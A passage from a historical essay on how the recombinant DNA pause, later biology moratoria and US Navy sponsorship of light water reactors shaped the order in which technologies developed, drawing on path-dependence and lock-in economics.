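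The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to assess the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. The signatories, who included Cohen and Boyer, acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

About 150 people, 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) reported that the participants agreed to let most work go ahead if researchers contained the new organisms. Researchers would match containment to the estimated risk of each experiment, starting with strict precautions and revising them as they learned more. The participants also agreed to defer a few kinds of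 experiment, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

On the day the conference ended, an NIH advisory committee adopted the draft statement as interim rules for federally funded research, which ended the general halt after seven months. In an article on human insulin, Johnson counts a two-year moratorium that ended with the full NIH guidelines of June 1976. Both dates are defensible, because scientists resumed work after seven months but remained under tight restrictions for several years.

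The National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) covered research that the agency supported. They rated each type of experiment on two scales, physical and biological containment, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, through P3, which put the whole laboratory under negative air pressure, to P4, which added airlocks and showers. Biological containment started at EK1, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 required a strain so weakened that, on average, one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required researchers to confirm that weakness in animals.

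In July 1976, after two public hearings on a laboratory that Harvard wanted to build, the City Council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, voted 5–4 for a three-month halt to recombinant DNA experiments. *Current Opinion*, published by Science for the People, a group of politically radical scientists, says the halt covered only experiments requiring P3 or P4 containment. The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* describes a halt to all recombinant DNA research, which the council later extended by four months. The narrower description is probably right, since it names the NIH categories.

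The council also appointed a board of seven residents, including a physician, a clerk and a nurse who was also a nun. None had done biological research. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, the board heard 75 hours of testimony and concluded unanimously that the work could proceed under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. In February 1977, the Cambridge City Council put those rules into an ordinance that, among other things, required each institution to write a manual of its procedures. Cambridge Day (2026) reports that eight other cities and two states later passed their own laws.

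### Safer bacteria before riskier experiments

At Asilomar, the participants realised that they could build bacteria and vectors that could barely multiply outside a laboratory. Berg and colleagues expected these to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude, and everyone at the meeting agreed to share improved versions freely. Time's *Making a Safer Microbe* reported that the geneticist Roy Curtiss volunteered to engineer a strain of *E. coli* that would quickly die if it escaped.

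The NIH then made researchers wait to do certain restricted experiments until somebody had built a suitable host and vector and the NIH director had certified them. By January 1977 the director had certified only two vectors for work with mammalian DNA. A third, pMB9, followed on 18 April and a fourth, pBR322, on 7 July.

The clearest change of order in this episode was that scientists developed specially weakened bacteria, as a safeguard, before doing the experiments that the NIH restricted. In 1974 several groups were planning to clone viral and animal DNA, and these bacteria did not yet exist. A simple delay would have given nobody a particular reason to develop them. The NIH rules gave the strongest reason to the people most eager to do the restricted experiments.

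Some of the safer tools would probably have appeared without the rules. Francisco Bolivar and Raymond Rodriguez designed the vector pBR322 in Boyer's laboratory to make cloning simpler, though they also reasoned that it would be less likely to pass between bacteria. Researchers would have adopted it for convenience alone. The weakened hosts are better evidence that the rules mattered, because researchers had little reason besides safety to use bacteria that die easily.

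The safeguard was also less useful than people had expected. According to the National Library of Medicine, Curtiss himself came to believe that experiments with the standard laboratory strain were harmless and urged the NIH to relax its requirements.

### The race to make insulin

Three groups trying to make insulin in bacteria found that the rules did not slow everyone equally. William Rutter and Howard Goodman led one at UCSF, Walter Gilbert led another at Harvard, and the third was Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded in 1976. The Institute of Medicine's *Sources of Medical Technology* (1995) describes Genentech as a small start-up with no income.

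Axel Ullrich, a German researcher at UCSF, began cloning the rat insulin gene in pBR322 in January 1977. He had heard through a chain of telephone calls that the NIH committee had just provisionally approved the vector, but he apparently did not know that the director still had to certify it. His group learned this on 4 February but kept working with the clones until early March, when Ullrich confirmed that he had the gene, the first cloned from a mammal. After Rutter spoke to the NIH's deputy director, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. In Cook-Deegan's main account, he then cloned the gene again in pMB9, after the NIH had certified that vector, and the university announced the result on 23 May.

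Later court findings cast doubt on the repetition. When the drug company Eli Lilly challenged the university's patent, a federal district court found in 1995 that the researchers had kept purified DNA from the first clones and had published data from it as if it came from pMB9. They had submitted their paper on 9 May, only three weeks after the certification. Gilbert, their former rival, testified that the published fragments matched the ones in Ullrich's notebook, and Ullrich agreed that one match was very unlikely to be chance. In 1997 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, reversed the finding of misconduct, but only because the choice of vector did not affect whether the university deserved a patent. The judges still wrote that pBR322 "appears to have been used".

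The group therefore probably destroyed its bacteria but used the results. If so, the breach and its aftermath delayed the announcement by less than three months. Rutter also testified that his scientists had waited for a better vector before starting, which adds a delay of unknown length. Neither delay made anybody safer. Cook-Deegan points out that pBR322 was safer than the vectors the NIH had already certified.

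Gilbert's group, in Cambridge, faced more obstacles. In November 1978, The Harvard Crimson's *A Scientific Race* (1978) reported that the group had spent the past year in MIT's P3 laboratory because Harvard's was unfinished. By July 1978 the group had bacteria that made a precursor of rat insulin, but it had to go to England to try the human gene. The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978) attributed this to less stringent British rules, while Yi writes that the work needed a P4 laboratory. Gilbert says in the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert* that they spent a month at Porton Down, a germ-warfare research centre, and failed.

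In a second interview, the DNA Learning Center's *Cloning the human insulin gene, Walter Gilbert*, he explains that his group thought they had the human gene until they got home and found that it was rat DNA from contaminated glass plates. The plates were the group's own, and the rules had left them with one attempt in a borrowed laboratory.

Genentech avoided natural genes. Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, at the City of Hope hospital near Los Angeles, built the insulin gene chemically. Bacteria carrying synthesised genes produced human insulin in August 1978, according to Invention & Technology's *The New Insulin*. Yi argues that this approach bypassed the NIH guidelines and that without Asilomar somebody else might have produced it first. Riggs later recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan".

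The reasoning behind the strictest containment didn't apply to synthetic genes, but they were not exempt from all oversight, so "bypassed" is probably too strong. The participants at Asilomar had worried most about random DNA fragments from warm-blooded animals, especially primates, because these might contain hidden viruses. A synthesised gene contains only the sequence the chemist intended. The Asilomar recommendations allowed researchers to clone purified DNA with a known function in low-risk laboratories, using existing vectors, if it was not toxic. But Berg and colleagues counted as toxic any substance that might disturb normal metabolism if a microbe made it inside the body, and insulin arguably qualifies. Genentech and Eli Lilly later submitted production plans to the NIH committee voluntarily.

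Genentech also had good chemists available, which may have been reason enough to choose synthesis. If Yi is right, the rules changed which design succeeded and who became rich from it. They did not cause another capability to be developed before bacterial insulin.

### How much time the rules cost

In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir *The Recombinant DNA Controversy* (2001), LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, wrote that Asilomar and the committee had probably delayed recombinant DNA research by no more than two or three years. He showed no calculation, and he had helped to run the system he was judging. But Genentech produced human insulin only four years after the Berg letter, so a much longer delay is hard to believe, at least for that product.

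Much of the delay to research came after the pause. Walters mainly criticized the 1976 guidelines for lacking a clear revision procedure, which meant that proposals to relax them could look like attempts to break them. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, one of the first scientists to urge caution, was complaining that the rules were not being relaxed fast enough. The NIH then relaxed them rapidly in the early 1980s. By about 1982 the committee had essentially finished the task the Asilomar participants had foreseen for it, and local institutions handled the little oversight that remained.

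Donald Fredrickson, who directed the NIH during the controversy, wrote that the rules "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks", because people learn how dangerous a type of experiment is partly by doing it. If a halt delays this knowledge as much as it delays the danger, it slows development without changing its order. Researchers partly avoided this problem by testing the containment separately. In May 1977, for example, Stanley Falkow's laboratory produced data showing that the plasmid pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest combinations available.

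### Why almost everybody complied

Cook-Deegan knew of no violation during the voluntary phase, but nobody was inspecting laboratories, so violations could have gone unnoticed. Even under the later guidelines, the public learned of the UCSF breach only when a journalist reported it, six months after Ullrich destroyed his bacteria. Still, researchers in the field gossiped and competed closely, so a flagrant violation would have been hard to hide for long.

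Few laboratories could do the work, and several inventors of the techniques had signed the letter. Most of the money came from the federal government, so a scientist who ignored the NIH could lose the funding needed to continue. The request was also short and specific, and a conference was already planned to reconsider it. Cook-Deegan compares the pause to motor racing, where drivers will hold their positions for a few laps under a caution flag but would not accept a permanent limit on their engines.

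The longer a halt lasts, the less likely it is that every laboratory will comply throughout. Suppose 30 laboratories can do an experiment and each has a 0.1 percent chance of breaking the halt in any month. The chance that all of them comply for seven months is 0.999²¹⁰, or about 81 percent. For ten years it is 0.999³⁶⁰⁰, or about 3 percent. These figures are invented, and the real chance of a breach probably rises as the rewards become clearer, which would make long halts even harder to maintain.

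Scientists also had a self-interested reason to comply, because Congress was considering bills to regulate the research. Fredrickson thought that those who disliked his committee would like a law even less. They could comply without believing the research was dangerous. Charles Thomas of Harvard called the hazards imaginary, but when investigators looked into an allegation against him, they found missing paperwork and no breach of the safety rules.

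Scientists followed the rules less strictly as the potential rewards grew. Yi quotes a writer who observed Boyer's laboratory in 1977 and thought that "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients in Israel and Italy while his university's review board was still considering his proposal. The board rejected it the day after he finished. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. Cook-Deegan concluded that research moratoria generally work but that isolated individuals may violate them.

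### The case against Asilomar

Critics have long objected to who attended the Asilomar meeting and what they discussed. Most of those invited were molecular biologists from universities and government. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by setting aside military uses and the genetic engineering of people. The organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss eugenics and control over the direction of research, but did not.

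The narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in three and a half days. It also limited what the pause could protect against, since containment is no defence against deliberate release. The guest list caused a more practical problem. Berg and colleagues admitted that little was known about how laboratory bacteria survive outside the lab, and that molecular biologists did not usually study this. Walters accepted that the list was narrow but thought this a minor fault in an 18-month process that had led to a public committee. The NIH broadened that committee's membership in late 1978.

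The second complaint is about money. In November 1974, while the halt was in force, Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique on behalf of Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed the Berg letter. Some Stanford scientists worried about how it would look to file for a patent while telling colleagues to go slow. Morrow and another co-author, Robert Helling, refused to sign away their claims as inventors.

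Stanford had a reasonable defence. The legal deadline for filing was close, the application covered work the inventors had already done, and filing it broke no promise. Cohen also argued that the university could use the patent to make companies follow the NIH guidelines, though Yi finds little evidence that patents made the work safer. The episode does show that the scientists kept competing while some experiments were suspended, and that competition over those experiments resumed as soon as the rules allowed.

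The most serious criticism is that scientists lost years guarding against a small danger. Experience with engineered genes showed within a few years that the risks were minimal, and nobody has since traced a public health crisis to the research.

Walters replied that nobody could have known this in 1973 or 1975, when biologists had no firm basis for estimating the harm but knew that work with microbes and tumour viruses had infected or endangered laboratory staff. This is a good defence of the decision to pause, but a weaker one of keeping the rules strict after the evidence had changed. Cook-Deegan adds that faith in scientists' self-regulation may have done more than anything else to prevent legislation, and an inflexible law could have delayed research more than the guidelines did.

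### Later pauses

Governments and scientists have since tried to halt other biological research, at very different stages of its development.

The controversial kind of gain-of-function research makes a pathogen more dangerous or more transmissible in order to study it. In 2011 two laboratories reported making a bird flu virus that could spread between mammals, and in January 2012 flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause, which they extended to a year. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. It lifted the funding pause in December 2017, after the health department set up a procedure for reviewing such projects.

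This pause began when scientists already had the capability, so it could delay further experiments but could not ensure that a defence existed before the first ones. Nobody made a new vaccine or drug a condition for restarting. The pause also covered only federal funding. Cook-Deegan notes that when the government had earlier refused to fund research on in vitro fertilisation, the work moved to private clinics, where officials could neither control nor monitor it.

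Heritable genome editing changes the DNA of an egg, sperm or embryo so that later generations inherit the change. The NIH committee announced that it would not "at present" consider proposals to alter inherited DNA in people, and Germany made doing so a crime. By 1997 every country that had addressed the question had restricted the practice. For years these rules hindered researchers little, because the methods were too unreliable to use on people. The rules began to matter more after 2012, when scientists introduced CRISPR, a much easier editing method. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to use heritable editing until its safety was established and society broadly agreed.

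In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years. The norm against heritable editing first faced a real test in 2012, after decades in which it had appeared to hold, and it was broken six years later. His case resembles Cline's because in both, one ambitious researcher went ahead of his colleagues and then lost his position. The norm survived, and the organisers of a further summit in 2023 again called heritable editing unacceptable for the time being.

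Of these halts, the one on mirror life came at the earliest stage of the technology's development. A mirror bacterium would be made of mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create them, and that funders refuse to support attempts, unless compelling evidence showed that they would not be dangerous. The group, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells themselves, thought the capability was at least a decade away.

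At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists discussed where research should stop, since individual mirror molecules may make useful drugs. In June 2026 Cambridge Day described mirror life as a modern parallel to the city's 1976 debate. The effort still depends mainly on the choices of scientists and funders. It is too early to call it a success, because nobody has yet been able to make a mirror bacterium and chosen not to.

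| Halt | Could anybody already do the work? | Length | What arrived in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | 7 months, then restrictions until about 1982 | Containment rules, weakened hosts and certified vectors |
| Gain-of-function funding | Yes | 3 years and 2 months | A federal review procedure |
| Heritable genome editing | Not reliably until after 2012 | From the 1980s, with a breach in 2018 | Better editing tools, but no agreed conditions for use |
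| Mirror bacteria | No | Since December 2024 | No safeguard that would make them acceptable |

### Applying the four tests

The recombinant DNA pause passes the first test, which requires two capabilities and a stage at which to compare them. The dangerous capability was cloning genes from animal viruses and mammals, and the protective one was growing the altered bacteria in a form that could not easily spread. The stage was laboratory use, since biologists already knew how to clone animal DNA before the pause began. The mirror-life effort fails this test so far because its supporters want to prevent a capability and have not named a protection that should come first. The gain-of-function pause put a review procedure in place, which may be valuable but is not a technology.

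The development of safer hosts and vectors was just as clearly intended. Berg and colleagues listed them among the measures that scientists could start on at once, and the NIH included them in its requirements. But nobody intended the rules to favour Genentech, so its victory was a side effect even if the rules caused it.

The third test is what would have happened otherwise. Morrow had already cloned frog DNA without a specially weakened host, and the Berg letter reported that several groups were planning experiments with viral and animal DNA. Some of those groups would very probably have gone ahead in 1974 or 1975. Curtiss offered to build his strain in response to the safety debate, so without that debate it would probably have come later or not at all. The contemporary evidence for this short counterfactual is good. It supports the claim that the order changed for the weakened hosts,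 and supports it less strongly for pBR322, which had other attractions. It does not show that the change prevented any harm, since the ordinary strain turned out to be safe enough.

The halt lasted seven months, and the whole delay was probably no more than two or three years. That was long enough to develop the safeguards, which needed only a couple of years of work by people who badly wanted to use them. By the time the NIH relaxed its rules, biologists had both the weakened bacteria and good evidence that most experiments did not need them.

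## Early military sponsorship: how light water reactors came to dominate

A sponsor can push one technology forward before its rivals are ready, whereas the biologists at Asilomar held experiments back until safeguards existed. In the early 1950s the US Navy paid for a pressurised water reactor to drive submarines. At the end of 2025 most of the world's power reactors were of the same basic type, and together the world's reactors could generate 400 gigawatts of electricity, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025*.

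Economists have used this history to argue that a small early lead can settle which technology people use for decades. If they are right, a sponsor with modest means could have a large effect by acting early. But the Navy did not set out to choose a reactor design for the world's power stations, and it is still unclear whether light water reactors are worse than the alternatives.

### Moderators, coolants and three rival designs

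A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons, which can split more atoms in a chain reaction. Slow neutrons are better than fast ones at splitting uranium-235, the form of uranium that most reactors run on, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down. They also need a coolant, a fluid that carries heat out of the reactor to make steam for a turbine.

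| Design | Moderator | Coolant | Fuel in early power stations | Main early users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water | The same water | Enriched uranium | United States |
| Heavy water | Heavy water | Usually heavy water | Natural uranium | Canada |
| Gas graphite | Graphite | Carbon dioxide gas | Natural uranium | Britain and France |

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235. Ordinary water absorbs so many neutrons that a light water reactor cannot run on natural uranium and needs fuel enriched in uranium-235. Graphite and heavy water absorb far fewer neutrons, but heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms each carry an extra neutron, is expensive to produce.

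Access to enriched fuel largely determined which reactor designs each country could build. According to Works in Progress' *Why British nuclear flopped*, enrichment at the time meant turning uranium into a gas and forcing it through thousands of porous metal barriers. The United States could enrich uranium on a large scale but refused to export it. Britain had already settled on gas-graphite reactors when its first enrichment plant started operating in the mid-1950s.

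Light water reactors come in two main forms. In a pressurised water reactor, high pressure stops the water from boiling, and the water passes its heat to a separate circuit where steam forms. In a boiling water reactor, steam forms in the reactor itself. In both, the water is also the moderator, so losing it stops the chain reaction. But the used fuel keeps producing heat, which can melt the core if nothing cools it.

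### Why a small lead can be decisive

The economist Brian Arthur, in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. At first they choose at random. Once one side happens to get far enough ahead, the remaining drivers are safer joining it, and eventually everyone drives on that side. Nobody could have predicted which side it would be, and it need not be the better one.

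This happens because some technologies, including reactors, have increasing returns, meaning that they become more attractive as they spread. A company that has built one reactor of a given type can build the next more easily. Operators learn to run that type, regulators write rules for it, and suppliers set up factories to make its fuel and parts. Some other technologies become less attractive as they spread. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as engineers use up the best sites for dams. With these technologies, the effects of early luck average out.

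Arthur's main model has two technologies and two types of buyer, each preferring a different technology. Buyers arrive in random order, and each type is equally likely to come next. Suppose each buyer gains 10 from the technology it prefers or 8 from the other, plus 1 for each earlier adoption of the technology it chooses.

While the two designs have similar numbers of adoptions, each buyer chooses the one they prefer. If design A leads by two adoptions, a buyer who prefers B gains the same from either, and we assume they choose B. If A leads by three, the same buyer gains more from A and chooses it. Every later buyer then chooses A too, so its lead keeps growing.

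Until one design leads by three, each new buyer moves A's lead up or down by one with equal probability. Let p(d) be the probability that A wins when it leads by d. Then p(d) is the average of p(d − 1) and p(d + 1), so it rises in a straight line from 0 at d = −3 to 1 at d = 3, which gives p(d) = (3 + d)/6. On average, one design wins after 9 − d² more adoptions.

| A's head start | Probability that A wins | Average number of further adoptions before one design wins |
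|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 9 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 8 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

A sponsor who pays for a single early adoption therefore raises a design's chance of winning from 50 to 67 percent, and one who pays for three guarantees that the design wins. This is an example of path dependence, in which a later outcome depends on earlier events, including small ones. *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'* (David, 2000) applies the term to processes that depend on chance events and cannot simply be reversed. Lock-in occurs when a technology's lead is so large that buyers no longer choose its rivals, even if those might have been better.

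A sponsor can undo lock-in, but the cost rises quickly with the lead. If A leads by L adoptions, a buyer who prefers B needs a subsidy of L − 2 to choose B, and a buyer who prefers A needs slightly more than L + 2, so the average is about L. Suppose a sponsor pays every buyer to choose B until A's lead falls to two and buyers start following their own preferences again. The sponsor would pay one buyer about 3 if the lead started at three, but 18 buyers a total of about 207 if it started at 20. In both cases, A would still have a 5/6 chance of winning when the subsidies ended.

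Arthur similarly concluded that once a market has locked in to one technology, small subsidies to the excluded technology achieve nothing, while large ones may drive out the dominant one.

The model is highly simplified. Its buyers cannot wait or consider what later buyers will do, and nobody owns either technology or cuts its price. In the version he published as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), Arthur noted that thinking ahead can make lock-in worse, since people may avoid a technology they expect others to abandon.

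### From a submarine to a power station

The economist Robin Cowan tested these ideas on reactors in *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990). He argued that light water reactors succeeded largely because the Navy gave them a head start, so they were already entrenched when other designs were ready for the civilian market.

Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, needed a reliable engine that would fit inside a submarine. He had much less reason to care about the price of electricity or the efficient use of uranium. Water suited his purpose because it served as both moderator and coolant. It also shielded the crew from radiation (Rofer, 2015, *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*).

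The Navy tried an alternative. Its first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, launched in January 1954 with a pressurised water reactor. Its second, the *Seawolf*, had a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, a metal that reacts strongly with water. The sodium reactor was less reliable, and the Navy replaced it with a pressurised water reactor after a few years. This was a fair comparison of submarine engines, but it did not show which design would make the cheapest electricity on land.

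The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Cowan argued that this made the US government impatient for a success in civilian nuclear power as well. A government in a hurry had good reason to use the design closest to completion, though with more time it might have built and compared several. After President Eisenhower promised peaceful nuclear power in December 1953, Rickover's team adapted a reactor meant for an aircraft carrier. Work began within months at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and the plant was running less than four years later.

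By Cowan's count, engineers were considering about 100 types of reactor in 1955 but only about 12 in 1958. Private companies had ordered no more than a handful of nuclear power stations by then, so it was mainly officials and engineers, rather than customers, who eliminated the other types.

Subsidies then extended light water's lead. Under a 1958 agreement with Euratom, the nuclear organisation of six western European countries, the United States offered loans and enriched fuel on easy terms to utilities that bought American designs. In the United States, General Electric and Westinghouse sold about a dozen light water plants at fixed prices in the mid-1960s and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them. They were subsidising these plants to get utilities to start buying, hoping to make money on later orders.

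France's change of design is the best evidence that light water's lead mattered outside the United States. France had developed its own gas graphite reactors, partly to avoid depending on American fuel. The state electricity company came to prefer light water, while the atomic energy commission defended the French design, which President Charles de Gaulle also favoured. De Gaulle resigned in April 1969, and his successor's government abandoned gas graphite before the end of the year. France later built one of the world's largest fleets of pressurised water reactors.

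### Where the history departs from the model

Works in Progress reports that by 1965 Britain had built more nuclear power stations than the United States, the Soviet Union and France combined, and all of Britain's were gas graphite. If a lead of a few adoptions is enough for a design to dominate, gas graphite should have won instead of light water.

Counting naval reactors would put light water ahead, since the US Navy had dozens of nuclear submarines by then. Counting them seems reasonable, because Westinghouse built reactors for both submarines and power stations and could use what it learned. But the model's result depends heavily on what counts as an adoption.

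Britain's reactor builders also probably gained less shared experience than they would have from building identical reactors. Between 1956 and 1971 Britain built 26 reactors of a type called Magnox, named after the magnesium alloy around its fuel. Competing groups of companies built them, each to a slightly different design.

The Magnox reactors also had technical disadvantages. Their fuel casing corroded rapidly above 400 degrees Celsius, so operators had to run them cooler, and they generated electricity about a third less efficiently than American light water reactors. A buyer in the mid-1960s could have rejected them on those grounds alone. Increasing returns and technical merit would therefore both have favored light water over Magnox, and their effects cannot be distinguished from the sales history.

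The French decision is ambiguous in the same way. By 1969 light water had received years of American spending, which in Arthur's model makes a design attractive. But the French electricity company would also have wanted the cheaper design if light water had been better all along.

### Did a worse design win?

Cowan reported that many engineers considered light water inferior to its rivals. One measure of a reactor's quality is its load factor, the electricity it produces as a share of what it could produce by running at full power all the time. Canada's heavy water reactors had higher load factors than most light water reactors in the 1970s and early 1980s, and several were among the highest in the world.

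But a load factor also depends on how well people run the reactor. The average load factor of American reactors, nearly all of them light water, rose from below 60 percent in 1980 to close to 90 percent in 2000, mostly because their owners learned to maintain and refuel them faster. Performance declined in Canada, where Ontario's electricity company decided in 1997 to take seven of its heavy water reactors out of service after finding serious problems with management and maintenance. Cowan published in 1990, before most of this was known.

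Costs are even harder to compare. Works in Progress cites an estimate that Magnox stations produced electricity for 8 pence per kilowatt hour over their lifetimes, in today's money, which is 5.3 pence less than Hinkley Point C, the pressurised water station under construction in England. But Britain built its Magnox stations under much lighter rules, and Hinkley Point C is exceptionally expensive. The magazine puts its cost per unit of electricity at six times that of a modern South Korean station. South Korea's newest reactors also use pressurised water, so who builds a reactor, and where, can affect its cost more than the choice of moderator does.

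The British government strongly supported a rival to the light water reactor, the advanced gas-cooled reactor (AGR). The AGR succeeded Magnox, used enriched fuel in steel casings, and ran much hotter than its predecessor. In theory it could convert more of its heat into electricity than a light water reactor. The Atomic Energy Authority, which had developed the AGR, wanted Britain to keep building gas-cooled graphite reactors, and it covertly helped one company prepare its bid for the first AGR station, Dungeness B.

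Atomic Power Constructions had not expected to win the contract for Dungeness B. Its engineers found that the boilers did not fit into the available space and had to redesign them. Workers welded steel badly, a major supplier went bankrupt, and the company itself collapsed four years into the project. The station's first reactor started up in 1983, 13 years late, and the station cost four times its budget. Nine years after the programme began, Britain had a working prototype but no commercial advanced gas-cooled reactor in operation.

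This record counts against the idea that a good alternative lacked only support. Yet the last two AGR stations, Heysham 2 and Torness, shared a design and took eight years to build, and Heysham 2 cost within 5 percent of its original estimate. Works in Progress concludes that the choice of technology need not have been fatal. The improvement fits Arthur's assumption that a design gets better with repetition, but the government had merged the rival builders into one company by then, so repetition was not the only change.

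By the time the AGR was working better, Britain had lost interest in it. The state electricity company argued for the pressurised water reactor partly because it was "proven mainstream worldwide technology", with some 150 in operation, against five AGR stations in Britain. This is an argument from increasing returns, since the AGR might have been as good if 150 had been built, but no buyer had a reason to pay for the first 100.

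Cowan acknowledged that nobody can prove light water was inferior. The other designs never received the same money and experience, so any comparison is with less developed rivals. There is some evidence on which design was better in 1955 or 1985, but nobody can observe how good heavy water or gas graphite would have become with light water's budget.

### What would count as a mistake

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis object in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that writers on lock-in often conflate three situations. In "first-degree" path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. In "second-degree" path dependence, people later regret a choice, though nobody could have known better when they made it. In "third-degree" path dependence, the mistake was avoidable, because somebody knew or could have found out that another choice was better and there was a practical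 way to make it.

The choice of light water shows that a market or a government failed only if it was an avoidable mistake. That would require somebody in the 1950s to have had good reason to believe that another design would produce cheaper or safer electricity, allowing for the cost of developing it. Engineers had plenty of opinions but no evidence that strong, so the choice looks at most like one that some people came to regret. It is easier to defend the weaker criticism that the US government knew it didn't know which design was best, and could have paid for a few more full-sized trials before the choice of designs narrowed.

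Liebowitz and Margolis also doubt that avoidable mistakes last long in markets, because somebody can usually profit by correcting them. They use an example from Arthur's 1989 article, in which the first ten adopters of technology A gain 10 each, and the gain per adopter rises by 1 with every ten adoptions. For technology B, the gain starts at 4 and rises by 3. Adopters who look only at their own immediate gain all choose A, even though B becomes more valuable after enough adoptions. With 100 adopters, the total gain would be 1,450 from A and 1,750 from B.

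But if somebody owns B, the owner can pay the first ten buyers 6 each and the next ten 3 each. After that, B is as attractive as a technology A that nobody has adopted, and it soon becomes more attractive. The owner spends about 90 to create 300 in extra value. A's owner could also offer subsidies, but has less to gain from winning. General Electric and Westinghouse did roughly the same with their fixed-price plants, but they were promoting the design that was already ahead, so their success does not show that the best design won.

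The history of video recorders supports the two economists' view that a head start can be overcome. Sony began selling Betamax in April 1975, two years before the rival VHS format reached American shops. VHS used a larger cassette that could record for longer, and by mid-1979 it was outselling Betamax by more than two to one. The equivalent in the reactor example is a new design that every buyer values at 25 beating an older one that they value at 10, despite the older design's ten earlier adoptions.

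In *Path Dependence* (1998), Liebowitz and Margolis reject other well-known cases too. The story that the QWERTY keyboard beat a better layout relies on a US Navy trial supervised by August Dvorak, who invented the rival layout. They also cite Van Vleck's finding that the small coal wagons on British railways, long a standard example of backwardness, suited British conditions well.

Their argument is weaker for reactors. They list nuclear power among the alleged accidents of history but do not examine it, and they concede that bad outcomes may persist where a state or an army, rather than a market, decides. Governments, armed forces and state electricity companies made most of the important decisions about reactors. A private company with a better design could not simply outbid them, especially while the United States controlled most of the enriched fuel available to its allies.

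### Influence without steering

The Navy had a large influence on civilian nuclear power but did not steer it, since steering means changing an outcome on purpose. Rickover wanted submarines that could stay underwater, and the spread of light water reactors to power stations was a by-product of building them.

Light water's rivals were also by-products of military programmes. John Lindberg notes in Nuclear Engineering International that many early reactors were gas-cooled or used heavy water because operators could refuel them while they were running, which helped in making plutonium for bombs. Britain's Magnox design descended from reactors built for that purpose. Without the US Navy, military needs would therefore still have shaped the competition, probably giving more weight to designs suited to weapons production.

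The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, later tried to steer reactor development and failed. Its head of reactor development, Milton Shaw, had worked under Rickover. From about 1968 he directed his division's money to a single design, a sodium-cooled "fast breeder" that would produce more fuel than it used, because officials expected uranium to run short. His division dropped its other new designs and cut its research on the safety of light water reactors.

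Prospectors then found more uranium, costs rose, and people began to worry that plutonium from breeders would help more countries to make bombs. The United States never built the large prototype it had planned at Clinch River, Tennessee. Shaw had a clear purpose, a budget and control over the laboratories, but he failed, partly because his forecast of demand was wrong.

Rofer, who was working at Los Alamos when the commission closed her division, believes that this decision set back reactor safety as well as leaving a few designs unused. Shaw cut research on what happens when a reactor loses its coolant, which was the problem in the meltdowns at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima in 2011. She suggests that with this research, engineers might have introduced improvements in time to prevent them. This is plausible for some improvements but hard to establish. Operators at Three Mile Island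 misread their instruments, and a tsunami cut off the power at Fukushima, so better knowledge of coolant loss may not have been enough. Rofer relied on public sources and says that fully explaining Shaw's decision would require archival research.

Her account does include an example of officials delaying a protective capability. The commission cut back safety research while American companies were selling light water plants in large numbers. Officials thought the safety problem was largely solved, because the Navy's reactors and Shippingport had run for a decade without a serious accident, and nobody had decided that the risk should come before the protection.

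### Reactors that do not use light water in 2026

Lindberg considers three ways other designs could end the dominance of light water reactors: a crisis in the existing technology, a change in regulation, or a niche market where a different design has an advantage. He doubts that a crisis would do this, because accidents and cost overruns have made governments and utilities less willing to build any reactor but have not made them switch designs. Regulation mostly favours light water reactors, because officials in many countries wrote their detailed rules with them in mind.

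Niche markets look more promising, and China has gone furthest with them. A Chinese high-temperature gas reactor at Shidao Bay entered commercial operation in December 2023. It uses a graphite moderator and helium coolant, and its two small reactor units drive one turbine of about 200 megawatts. The World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database* now lists a 600-megawatt successor at Xuwei among its most recent construction starts. The successor is meant to supply steam to a neighbouring petrochemical complex. Factories need hotter steam than a light water reactor can easily produce, so the gas reactor doesn't have to generate electricity more cheaply than light water reactors do.

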